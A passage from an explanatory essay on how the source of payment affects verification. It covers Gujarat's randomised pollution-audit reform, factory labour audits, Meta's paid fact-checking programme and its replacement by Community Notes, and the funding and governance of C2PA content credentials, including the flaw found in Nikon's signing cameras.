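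Nearly all the reductions came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The board's penalties probably explain this, since they gave plants slightly over a limit little reason to clean up even when audits were honest. When the board's own inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10 per cent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent of cases.

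In a parallel experiment, the researchers raised government inspections at randomly chosen plants from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The board issued more citations, but the preliminary results in Duflo and colleagues' report to 3ie showed no statistically significant fall in pollution. The estimated effect was about half that of the audit reform, and too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

The reform had no clear effect on the share of plants that submitted audits. In a typical year about 30 per cent submitted none, even though the law allowed the board to close them for it. The researchers suspect that under the old system especially dirty plants were among those that submitted no audit.

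### Which part did the work?

The experiment changed several incentives at once, so it cannot show what would have happened if the researchers had changed only the source of the money. Leniency pays when q × V is greater than d × R. Random assignment lowered q by taking away the plant's power to replace a strict auditor. The back-checks raised d, the chance of exposure. The higher fee may have raised R, since an auditor expelled from the scheme had more to lose. All these changes made honesty more attractive, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately.

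Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants kept choosing their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract work, even with back-checks. An assigned auditor whose fee does not cover laboratory tests may still invent the results. The reasoning is sensible, but the experiment did not test any of it directly.

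The accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started a year later. Under the new system, the pollution that auditors reported fell during 2009, as expected if plants were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began at the start of 2010, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the old system stayed flat. Auditors had apparently still been understating pollution in the first year, even though they were working for a fixed fee, at plants they had not chosen, with a one in five chance of a back-check.

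However, every auditor in the new system became eligible for accuracy pay at the same time, so the jump could reflect something else that changed between the two years. The researchers had also used the first year's readings to show each auditor how accuracy would be measured. Some auditors may have improved because they saw how closely their numbers were being checked.

The evidence that back-checks mattered in their own right is weaker. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old system in late 2010, audit firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at those plants. They may have realised that any audit could now be followed by a second measurement.

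A blogger writing as gulzar05 (2015) objected that the main result was obvious, since auditors would naturally do better when the firms they audit neither select nor pay them. Some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings, so the blogger considered the old system too weak a standard of comparison. But the court had ordered that system and the board was using it, and similar arrangements are common in other industries. The size of the effect and the plants' response were also hard to predict. The blogger did accept that the study helped to overcome resistance inside the board.

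### The cost, and what Gujarat kept

Duflo and colleagues estimated for 3ie that proper measurements cost about 400 dollars more per plant per year than the old audits and that back-checks added 180, for a total of 580 dollars more. Their journal article puts the full cost at about 1,300 dollars per plant, including some of what plants spent on pollution control, and the benefits at about 7,300 dollars. The benefits are much less certain than the cost of the audits because the researchers lacked good Indian figures for the harm done by each pollutant and instead used the rates at which China and Colombia charge polluters. They told 3ie that they could not rule out a net benefit of zero.

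During the experiment, the central pool held money raised for the study. A permanent scheme would need another source, and the researchers recommended charging the plants. Some people now propose a central pool for AI evaluators too.

The board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, a set fee and independent rechecks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent. They introduced only the first two, in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor board officials can influence the assignments, and the plants pay a fixed fee. As of 2019, board officials were reading the reports themselves, and no outside experts were re-measuring pollution at the plants. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable". 3ie thinks a shortage of staff or money, or pressure from existing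 auditors, may explain the delay.

Without on-site rechecks, the board also had no good way to pay auditors for accuracy. Gujarat therefore adopted a combination that the researchers never tested. The 81 per cent fall in false reports may not carry over to it, because an auditor who no longer needs to please the plant can still save money by skipping the measurements.

Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the Gujarat model, but 3ie reported in 2019 that neither had changed its system in practice. In a 2017 order, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board had said that it would select auditors at random and pay them, while medium-risk plants would pay the board a set yearly fee. In return, plants that submitted an audit would be exempt from routine inspections.

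India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025, as reproduced by TaxTMI, require random assignment of auditors to projects. But companies may also hire their own auditors to check their compliance, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), and experts warned that the scheme would depend on the auditors' independence. Nearly half the approved posts at state pollution boards were vacant in 2025, so many boards would struggle to recheck the auditors' work.

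### When factories pay for their own labour audits

Clothing, toy and electronics brands face a similar problem with their suppliers' factories. Many hire auditors to look for child labour, unpaid wages or blocked fire exits, but these audits can miss lethal dangers. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows had trapped some of the victims.

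*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or a middleman paid for others. When the factory or middleman paid, auditors recorded about 8 per cent fewer violations, or 5.9 instead of an average of 6.5.

The comparison follows the same factories over time, so it does not simply reflect better factories paying for their own audits. The researchers also accounted for violations tending to fall with each audit. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that a factory's record did not determine their choice. But nobody assigned the payer at random or went back to count the violations again. Auditors may have missed problems when the factory paid, or the factories may have been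 in better shape at those times.

The 8 per cent difference is in the number of problems found, so it is not directly comparable with Gujarat's 81 per cent, which measures false reports. The factories also had less control than Gujarat's plants, since the brand usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. If the difference is real, a factory that pays for its audit can get somewhat more lenient treatment even when it has little freedom to choose the auditor.

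Who paid was also only one of several influences on the results. Mixed-gender teams recorded about 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams at the same factory, a difference nearly as large as the one linked to who paid. Teams found about 4 per cent fewer violations when a member had visited the factory before, and better-trained teams found more. Short and colleagues found in interviews that auditing companies mostly chose their teams by language and availability, and that few of the brands tried to influence the choice.

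## Fact-checking paid for by Meta

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016, amid concern about the platform's part in that year's elections. Unlike bond issuers and the Gujarat factories, which paid for checks on themselves, Facebook paid for checks on what its users posted, so it had less reason to want lenient verdicts. But a harsh rating could still anger a politician with power over the company, and too few checks could bring demands for regulation.

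### How the programme worked

To take part, an organisation had to sign the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism non-profit. Signatories must disclose their funders, owners and methods, and document their work so that others can repeat it. European organisations could later qualify through a second body, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. Certified organisations then applied to Meta, which chose its partners from among them.

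The British charity Full Fact joined in January 2019. Full Fact's *Frequently asked questions* (2019) explains that Facebook users flagged posts they suspected were false, and the charity's staff decided which of them to check. Meta's software also picked out suspicious posts. The checker researched a post, published an article about it and gave it a rating. Press Gazette listed nine ratings in 2019, including "false", "mixture", "satire" and "prank generator". By the end of 2020 Facebook had cut them to six: false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire and true.

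When a partner rated a post false, Meta showed it to fewer people, attached a warning that linked to the partner's article, and notified users who had shared it. Meta decided the consequences of each rating, and partners could not remove posts or accounts.

Meta's software also applied the labels to copies of a post, so a small number of checks could have a wide effect. Popular Information's *The facts about Facebook's fact-checking program* counted 302 checks of Facebook content by the American partners in January 2020, or about ten a day. In 2025 Meta put fact-checking labels on 49.3 million pieces of content in the European Union, according to company reports cited in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026).

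### What Meta paid

Facebook paid its partners a fixed fee for each article. In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, people familiar with the contracts put the fee at about $800 in the United States and roughly a quarter of that in developing countries. From the start of 2019, Facebook also capped the articles it would pay for, typically at 40 a month for each organisation. With a cap of 40, a partner could earn at most about $32,000 a month in the United States and $8,000 in a developing country.

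Some partners earned more per check than others. Nieman Lab reported that Full Fact made $171,800 in six months of 2019 and that the French newspaper Libération made $245,000 in 2018. That was about $1,790 for each of Full Fact's 96 checks and about $845 for each of Libération's 290.

According to Full Fact's *Funding*, the sum the charity could claim depended on how much checking it did. Meta paid it £342,712 under the programme in 2025, about 11 per cent of its income. Fox News reported that the American fact-checker PolitiFact got more than 5 per cent of its 2024 revenue from the programme. In the IFCN's survey for 2025, 38 per cent of the 85 partners that answered the question got more than half their revenue from it.

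Outsiders often could not find out how much Meta paid a particular partner. The journalist Gretel Kahn interviewed seven organisations in early 2025 for the Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact*. Several declined to give figures because they had signed non-disclosure agreements with Meta. The IFCN's code obliged them to name Meta as a funder, but a reader who knows only the name cannot tell whether losing the contract would cost the checker 5 per cent of its income or 90 per cent.

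Meta said in April 2022 that it had contributed more than $100 million since 2016 to programmes supporting its fact-checking efforts. That total may include more than fees for individual checks, because Meta also gave grants, such as $1 million for work on Covid-19 and another $1 million for work on climate misinformation.

### The exemption for politicians

Partners could rate only material presented as factual reporting, which excluded satire and opinion. More importantly, they generally could not fact-check politicians' posts or advertisements.

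The effects of Facebook's policy were visible in the British general election of December 2019. First Draft's *Thousands of misleading Conservative ads side step scrutiny thanks to Facebook policy* found that nearly 90 per cent of the party's advertisements from the first days of December used figures that Full Fact had already challenged. Full Fact could publish its objections on its own website but could not attach a rating to the advertisements, where the people targeted would have seen it.

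Facebook also applied the rule to posts by people who were not politicians. During the campaign, the Conservative Party edited a video of the Labour politician Keir Starmer so that he appeared unable to answer a question about Brexit. Full Fact accepted that it could not rate the party's own post, but it rated copies shared by ordinary users and non-political pages. Facebook told it to remove those ratings (Tobitt, 2020, *Facebook told Full Fact to remove fact-check ratings on doctored video*). Full Fact said it was surprised, because the guidelines protected a politician's direct and unedited speech, and this video was neither.

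Full Fact left its article about the video online and deleted only the lines giving the Facebook rating. Its finding did not change, but Facebook users who came across the video no longer saw the finding. The policy stayed ambiguous until Facebook clarified it in September 2020, before the American presidential election.

### From politicians' claims to viral posts

The best-known American fact-checkers became known for checking what politicians said. Over the following years, the field moved towards debunking viral posts, a change that the media researchers Lucas Graves, Valérie Bélair-Gagnon and Rebekah Larsen call the "debunking turn". Meta's programme paid for this debunking but, because it exempted politicians, for very little checking of what they said.

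Within a year, the partnership had led FactCheck.org to shift more resources to fake viral claims, its managing editor, Lori Robertson, said in 2017, according to Nieman Lab (2017). It was debunking two or three a week for Facebook. At PolitiFact, seven people were checking one or two fake stories a day while also covering a new and very busy White House, so time spent on hoaxes left less for other work. Aaron Sharockman of PolitiFact said that even a popular false story might wait a few days for a check.

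Meta's money was not the only reason fact-checkers turned to viral hoaxes. Hoaxes became a public concern after the 2016 election, and some fact-checkers would have covered them anyway. Robertson's account is direct evidence for only one organisation, so it cannot show how much of the worldwide shift was due to the payments.

Organisations could also check social media posts for Meta without giving up their existing work. At RMIT University in Melbourne, a unit run with the Australian Broadcasting Corporation checked claims by public figures, while a separate unit, RMIT FactLab, checked social media posts in partnership with Meta. Full Fact also kept checking political claims alongside its work for Facebook.

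Full Fact used the programme mainly to check claims that could hurt people. In the first six months, the charity checked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, whether a tampon helps a stabbing victim, and whether a caller who cannot speak should press 55 after dialling Britain's emergency number. Such claims can be dangerous even if no politician has made them. Full Fact (2020) judged the programme worthwhile and recommended that other internet companies copy it. However, the charity wanted much more information about how far the posts in the queue had spread and what its checks achieved.

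A flat fee also influences what fact-checkers choose to check. If a partner gets $800 whether it spends an afternoon exposing a doctored photograph or a week checking a government's employment figures, the photograph pays more per hour. Full Fact's emphasis on harm suggests professional judgement can outweigh this incentive, but the incentive is strongest for organisations with little other income.

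Fact-checkers appear to be partly returning to politics as Meta's funding shrinks. In the IFCN's survey, the share of organisations working mostly on political content rose from 11 per cent in 2024 to 19 per cent in 2025, while the share working mostly on other online falsehoods fell from 31.4 to 24.1 per cent. This shift is consistent with Meta's payments having pulled fact-checkers towards viral posts. But the survey did not track a fixed group of organisations or ask why they had changed, and more than half still divided their work about equally between the two.

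### Did the money soften verdicts?

No published study appears to show that Meta's payments made fact-checkers' verdicts more lenient. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, a scholarly commentary on the end of the American programme, cites research into whether fact-checkers were putting the platforms' interests ahead of their democratic mission. That question is about priorities, and raising it does not establish that anyone changed a rating to please Meta.

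To test whether payment from Meta leads to softer verdicts, researchers would need paid and unpaid checkers to rate the same posts, similar to the comparison of S&P and Moody's in the early 1970s. Few outsiders rate the posts that Meta's partners choose, and it is hard to tell which partners had the most to lose because their contracts are secret.

The contracts gave fact-checkers some protection. Under those described to the BBC, the fee was the same for a harsh rating as for a mild one. Full Fact said that Facebook had no control over what it checked, wrote or concluded, and that no Facebook employee saw a check before it was published. Meta also had no obvious reason to care about the verdict on most posts. A partner was unlikely to lose its contract for calling a fake cancer cure false, for example, even if that contract supplied most of its income.

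The risk was greater when the people behind a post had influence. Meta suspended RMIT FactLab from the programme during Australia's 2023 referendum campaign on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. Crikey reported that the suspension followed pressure from the campaign against the Voice and from News Corp publications, which had accused the unit of bias after it debunked a claim. The IFCN said FactLab was in good standing and that it expected to renew the unit's membership shortly. Whatever Meta's reasons, other partners could see that they might lose their contracts if their checks led to a political fight.

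There is better evidence on whether the ratings were too harsh. In one reporting period, Meta reduced the reach of 13,876,973 pieces of content in the European Union because of fact-checkers' ratings, and it later reversed 1,849 of those decisions, or about one in 7,500. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* notes that this was the lowest reversal rate for any kind of content that Meta demoted. Many people never contest a rating, so the true error rate was probably higher. The reversal rate also can't be used to judge whether ratings were too lenient, because people don't appeal against ratings that favour them.

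### Why Meta left

On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end the programme in the United States. He said that the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, told Fox News that the bias lay in what they chose to check, which is a complaint more about coverage than about the accuracy of individual verdicts.

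Fact-checkers rejected the charge. Chris Morris, the head of Full Fact, wrote in *How our fact checking work with Meta makes a real-world difference* that the charity checked claims from all political sides with equal rigour. Neil Brown, president of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, said that fact-checkers had never censored anything and that "Meta always held the cards", since the company decided what happened to a post after fact-checkers rated it.

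If one group posts more false claims, an impartial checker will rate more of its posts false, so unequal numbers would not prove bias. Kahn cites a large American study which found that right-leaning users shared more misinformation than left-leaning users and were fact-checked more often. Fact-checkers could still have been biased in what they chose to check, but Meta published no evidence of this and had earlier described the programme as a success.

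*The Art of the (Platform) Deal* argues that Meta gave up fact-checking to win favour with the incoming administration. Trump said the change was probably a response to his threats against the company.

Meta's partners lacked independence under either explanation. Meta says it ended the contracts because it disliked what the fact-checkers had chosen to check. If the real reason was pressure from Trump, the partners lost their income because a politician had power over Meta. The safeguards that kept Facebook's staff away from individual checks did not protect the partners in either case.

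The contracts also offered little security. Lead Stories, an American fact-checker whose main client was Meta, had signed a new one-year agreement only three weeks before the announcement. The managing editor of Check Your Fact, another partner, told Fox News that the outlet would be finished within months, and it stopped publishing in April. Meta began testing the replacement in March 2025. Three weeks later, in April, it closed the American programme and started showing the replacement's results to the public.

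### Fact-checkers after the withdrawal

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. Meta's average share of their revenue fell from 45.5 per cent in 2024 to 34.3 per cent in 2025. Grants became the largest source, mostly because Meta's share had fallen, as the grant share rose only from 45.3 to 46.2 per cent. TikTok's share dropped from 11.9 to 5.1 per cent.

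These averages are rough. The shares published for the eleven sources add up to about 128 per cent, so they cannot all be averages over the same organisations. Ryan's (2025) description in *2025 census* suggests that the figure of about 45 per cent for 2024 covered only organisations in Meta's programme. A typical fact-checker, counting those outside the programme, therefore depended on Meta less than that figure implies.

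In the survey, 76 per cent of organisations called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis, and 22.6 per cent said they were sustainable. Revenue fell at 45 per cent of the organisations surveyed, and 38 per cent cut full-time staff. More than half got at least half their income from a single source. Meta was not the only cause of these problems, because the United States government cut its foreign aid in the same year.

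Fewer organisations also covered each topic in the survey. The share checking claims about climate science fell from 75.2 to 55.5 per cent, and the share checking historical claims fell from 59.9 to 40.1 per cent. Coverage of public health and elections fell much less, and more than 85 per cent of organisations still covered each. The network could not tell whether organisations had narrowed their scope deliberately or had fewer people, but an organisation that cuts staff will probably drop its less urgent subjects first.

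Most organisations survived. The Reporters' Lab at Duke University, which has counted the world's fact-checking projects since 2014, found 443 in June 2025, nearly 160 of them in Meta's programme. A year later, *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) put the total at 437. During 2025 only 10 projects opened while more than 30 stopped, the first time closures had outnumbered openings by three to one. The closures included Logically Facts, based in Ireland, which had lost its income from Meta and TikTok. In the United States the number of projects fell from 65 to 61.

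A count of fact-checking projects can miss cuts within each one. A newsroom that drops from ten fact-checkers to two still counts as one project. The Dispatch, a conservative American publication and former Meta partner, promised in 2025 to continue fact-checking without Meta's money, but it updated its fact-checking section only once between October 2025 and June 2026. Its editor said that some fact-checks had appeared under other labels. Across the field, fact-checkers used a common tagging system for search engines on about 38,000 articles in the first five months of 2025, about 6 per cent fewer than the 40,500 in the same months of 2024. Most of Meta's foreign contracts were still running during that period.

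### Community Notes, an unpaid replacement

In the United States, Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system the social network X already used. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers decide which notes the public sees. Volunteers must be adults whose accounts are in good standing and at least six months old. A note can be up to 500 characters and must link to a source.

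Other contributors then rate the note as helpful or not helpful. Their ratings count only after they have rated ten notes, because the software uses each person's record to work out who normally disagrees with whom. A note needs support from people who have disagreed in the past to be published, so a majority alone is not enough.

Meta (2025) illustrates this with three contributors, Alex, Harshita and Maria. Alex and Harshita rate five notes about football videos as helpful, while Maria rates all five as unhelpful. If only Alex and Harshita like a note, it will not appear, because they usually agree. If Maria likes it as well, it has a better chance of appearing. The real calculation is more complex, and Meta gives no fixed number of ratings that a note needs.

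Volunteers are unpaid, so Meta cannot put financial pressure on them. The system also covers people whom the paid programme did not. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors can add notes to posts by politicians and by Meta's own executives, but not to advertisements. However, a published note does not reduce a post's reach, whereas a rating of "false" under the paid programme did.

The requirement for agreement creates a different gap in coverage. Mündges argues that it gives partisans a veto, because they can block an accurate note by refusing to rate it helpful. Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, worries that the most polarising false claims will therefore go without notes. An independent check would often be most useful for these claims.

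Output grew quickly after a slow start. In September 2025 Meta reported that contributors had written 15,000 notes, of which about 900 (6 per cent) had been published. A year later it reported more than 50,000 notes and 1.4 million contributors, and said notes now appeared on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks had under the American programme.

Meta's volunteers can write many notes and still miss the falsehoods that professional fact-checkers debunk. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0 per cent carried a note, compared with 20.5 per cent of the debunked posts on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about a children's vaccine and about voter fraud in New York. The sample comes from a single fact-checker,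 and Meta replied that its system was newer than X's and needed time. But if AFP's choices are a fair guide to which false posts matter, the volunteers are missing nearly all of them on Instagram.

Mündges compares the 50,000 American notes with the 49.3 million labels in the European Union. The comparison exaggerates the difference in human effort, because software applied most of the European labels to copies of posts. He says that each copy needs its own note, but Meta's current rules allow a note to cover identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, though only after contributors vote to extend it.

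Notes can also arrive too late. LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, told Meta's Oversight Board that a note on X took an average of 14 days to appear, long after most people had seen the post. The network's members stand to lose income if notes replace them.

The volunteers need sources, and many of these come from paid fact-checkers. Research cited in *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* found that fact-checks were the third most common source in X's notes, behind Wikipedia and other posts on X. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, a 2025 study by Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, found that notes cited fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. Professional work was especially important for notes on claims that were part of a larger misleading story, such as a conspiracy theory, where a volunteer would otherwise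 have to sort through a lot of material alone.

Notes therefore have the same free-rider problem as bond research. When a volunteer links to a fact-check, the platform can benefit without paying the organisation that produced it. If enough platforms do this and nobody else replaces the lost funding, there will be fewer fact-checks to cite.

On X, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to figures from the publication Indicator that Mündges quotes. AI can write notes much faster than volunteers, but it also needs reliable sources, and people who disagree with each other still have to approve the notes.

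### Where the programme stands outside the United States

Meta's paid programme was still running everywhere outside the United States in September 2026. On 9 September, the company began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, including Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela, but not in Portuguese-speaking Brazil, its largest market in the region. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), people in the test countries can sign up as contributors, and professional fact-checking continues while notes are hidden from the public. Meta intends to end the paid programme in those countries once it is confident that notes work, but it has given no date and announced no changes elsewhere.

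The American decision already affects fact-checking abroad. Users in other countries cannot see American notes, and Meta discourages foreign fact-checkers from rating posts by publishers outside their own country. Mündges points out that a false story from an American publisher can therefore reach the rest of the world without a note or a rating.

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists the notes' reliance on fact-checks among the Board's reasons. Both news reports came from AFP, which is one of Meta's partners in Latin America.

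Meta says it will judge the results country by country. It has not said how many notes would be enough, how quickly they would have to appear, or what result would persuade it to keep paying fact-checkers.

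## Content credentials paid for by technology companies and signers

Meta's fact-checkers investigated whether posts were true, while content credentials record only which camera or program produced a file and how the file has changed since. A real photo of a flood can have valid credentials and a false caption. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Its members fund the standard, and the makers of cameras and software pay for the certificates that let their products sign files.

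### From the camera to the screen

When a photographer takes a picture, a supported camera creates a record called a manifest, with details such as the time and the equipment. It also calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the image, and signs the record with a secret key. Editing programs can add signed records of later changes. The manufacturer decides which models have the feature and what it costs. Canon (2026), for example, launched a service for news organisations that works with two of its high-end cameras, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II, and charges to activate it.

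Anyone can create a key, so a viewer needs to know whose key it is. A certificate authority, a company that checks identities and issues digital certificates, confirms that the key belongs to a particular product. The certificate identifies the camera or program, not the photographer. The product's maker chooses and pays the authority, much as a bond issuer chooses and pays a rating agency. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the standard is free to use, but each authority sets its own prices for certificates.

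Anyone can set up a certificate authority too, so C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. C2PA's steering committee governs that list.

Finally, a website or app reads the file, checks the signature against the trust list and shows the result. The company that runs it pays for this work and decides whether the public sees the result. The person looking at the photo pays nothing and has no say at any stage.

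### Who runs the standard

According to C2PA's *Membership*, its steering committee had eleven members in November 2026: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic, which makes authentication software. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reported that TikTok's seat was announced that July. Companies join the committee by invitation.

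The Joint Development Foundation, C2PA's legal host, published C2PA's membership fees in its membership agreement. In a copy from July 2025, steering members paid $27,000 a year, general members paid $5,000 and contributors paid nothing. Paying members also had to hold a separate Linux Foundation membership. In a version dated October 2025 on an unofficial website, the steering fee is $35,000.

If all eleven steering members and 37 general members paid the July 2025 rates, C2PA would collect about 480,000 dollars a year. The fee is trivial for Google or Amazon, and losing any one steering member's fee would barely affect C2PA's finances. Steering members get their influence from their seats on the committee, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs the votes of three-quarters of its active members, so any three of the eleven could block a decision.

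General members can join the working groups that write the specifications, but they do not sit on the committee. They include Canon, Nikon, the Associated Press and the human rights group WITNESS. DigiCert and SSL.com, which sell certificates, are also general members, so they help to write rules that create demand for their products. Several hundred contributors, including the Nigerian news site Katsina Post, take part for free. They can join only the groups the committee opens to them, and they cannot vote on decisions that need a three-quarters majority.

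The Content Authenticity Initiative, a separate organisation, promotes the standard and supplies much of the software for using it, free of charge. Its website also hosts Verify, a public tool for inspecting credentials. Adobe founded the initiative in 2019, as Digiday's *Tech giants adopt AI content standards* notes. Adobe also sells editing programs that sign files and has a seat on the body that sets the rules.

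### Getting a product approved

Early signers relied on an interim trust list, which C2PA maintained informally. In June 2025 C2PA launched a conformance programme to replace it. A company that wants its product to sign files must now enter into a legal agreement, show that the product follows the specification and describe how it protects its signing keys. Authorities on the official trust list may issue certificates only to products that pass.

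C2PA stopped adding certificates to the interim list on 1 January 2026, though those already on it work until they expire. In February 2026 the Verify tool still used the frozen list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, so it could fail to recognise a product that had followed the newer, stricter rules.

The programme has two assurance levels. Level 2 requires stronger protection, including keys stored in secure hardware, and the certificate records which level applies. The levels measure how well a product resists tampering, not whether its pictures are truthful.

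At first, C2PA relied on applicants' own statements that they met the requirements. Scott Perry, who advised it on the programme, said this was because "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable", according to a summary of his talk in Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). C2PA planned to add independent checks and higher levels later. Applicants do have to submit diagrams and documents, and programme staff can question them. But reading a company's description of its own security is a much weaker test than the Gujarat back-checks, in which engineers went to the plant and measured again.

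The people running the programme also work for companies it assesses. A task force with three co-chairs administers it. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, one co-chair names the other two as employees of Google and the chip designer Arm. The same article announces that Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the highest level. Nothing suggests that Google got an easy review, and its engineers may well know more about secure phones than anyone C2PA could hire, but outsiders must rely on C2PA's own assurance that the review was rigorous.

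### The price of signing

C2PA had not set a fee for the conformance programme when Perry spoke in May 2025, though it planned to. Much of the cost comes from other work. Shanley (2026), in *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, lists key protection, certificate renewal, legal work and keeping up with changes to the specification. The list is plausible, even though DigiCert has a reason to make the work sound hard, because the article is on its website and recommends a DigiCert service that handles all of it.

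SSL.com began giving away some certificates in May or June 2026 (its website gives both dates). In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, its chief executive, Grove, writes that "Provenance shouldn't be a premium feature." He argues that small teams build much of the innovative software in this field and that many of them cannot afford a contract priced for large companies.

SSL.com sells a premium tier, and the limits of its free tier could push customers towards it. On the free tier, a product gets one Level 1 certificate for a year and a yearly allowance of trusted timestamps, which prove that a signature dates from before the certificate expired. Without a timestamp, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires. SSL.com's *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document* gives the allowance as 2,500, while Grove gives 10,000. If 100 people each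 took one signed photo a day with a free app, the smaller allowance would last 25 days and the larger one 100. A successful toolmaker would soon have to pay or switch suppliers.

The offer also does not cover the work of passing the conformance programme. SSL.com's *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* offers paying customers templates and access to specialists who can help them pass. Indian rating agencies similarly sold advice to companies they rated, and gave those companies more generous ratings. SSL.com has less room to favour its clients because C2PA decides who passes, but it still profits when more applicants succeed.

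There is little direct evidence on who goes without credentials. Grove's claim about small toolmakers comes from a seller promoting its own offer. Freelance photographers do not have to buy certificates themselves, but they need a device or program whose maker has one. A Pixel 10 is one such device and costs much less than a professional camera. Canon designed its service around the workflows of news organisations, which a freelancer may not have.

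A newsroom in a poorer country can likewise use somebody else's approved product. If it wants to sign files with its own software, it faces the same legal and security work as a large broadcaster, with fewer staff to do it. The cost probably affects which pictures have credentials more than the verdicts on those that do. Authentic pictures from people with old equipment will more often lack credentials, and viewers may wrongly distrust them as a result.

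### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon introduced its authenticity service, aimed mainly at media organisations and creators, with an update for the Z6III camera in August 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a serious flaw. He used the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots, to get the Z6III to sign an image from a camera without credentials. He later made his camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

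The certificate correctly identified the signature as coming from a genuine Nikon camera, but the camera had signed a picture it had not taken. A certificate authority could have checked Nikon's identity correctly and still missed this.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. It told users by email that the credentials on their existing images were no longer valid as proof of where the images came from. Nikon paid for the repair and was embarrassed, but photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost the benefit of the service, and any who had relied on those credentials when selling pictures had to find another way to prove them genuine.

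Revocation did not fully work either. Cameras that stayed disconnected from Nikon's online service could keep signing. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the fake. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to change the default. He thought Nikon had done all it could. One photographer found the flaw, publicised it and reported the weakness in the tools, which suggests how much the system depended on outsiders at that stage.

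### Whether platforms show the credentials

Several companies that fund C2PA also run social networks, where most people would come across the credentials. In late 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

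A second audit in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos, found some improvement. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Indicator also found that Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to attach content credentials to images from its own AI generator.

C2PA membership is a poor guide to a platform's performance. Pinterest is not listed among C2PA's members, yet it tied for first place with LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft. Some failures occurred because companies read one another's data inconsistently. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that Pinterest recognised the C2PA data in OpenAI's images but not in Google's. Meta marked its images with a different type of data, which Instagram could read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube ignored.

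These audits tested labels on AI content, which platforms can also apply using other signals. They are weaker evidence of how often a genuine news photo keeps its credentials on the way to a reader. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* reported a similar result, with one of the eight apps telling users that the video was not real. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, conceded to Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it without showing it to users.

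A platform can pay its membership fee, help write the standard and still show its users no content credentials. It loses no income by leaving them out, and a label may make a popular post less popular. The audits cannot establish that this is why platforms leave them out, since software problems would cause many of the same failures. In December 2026, Instagram put more of the responsibility for labeling AI content on the people who post, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026).

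### Detectors run by AI developers

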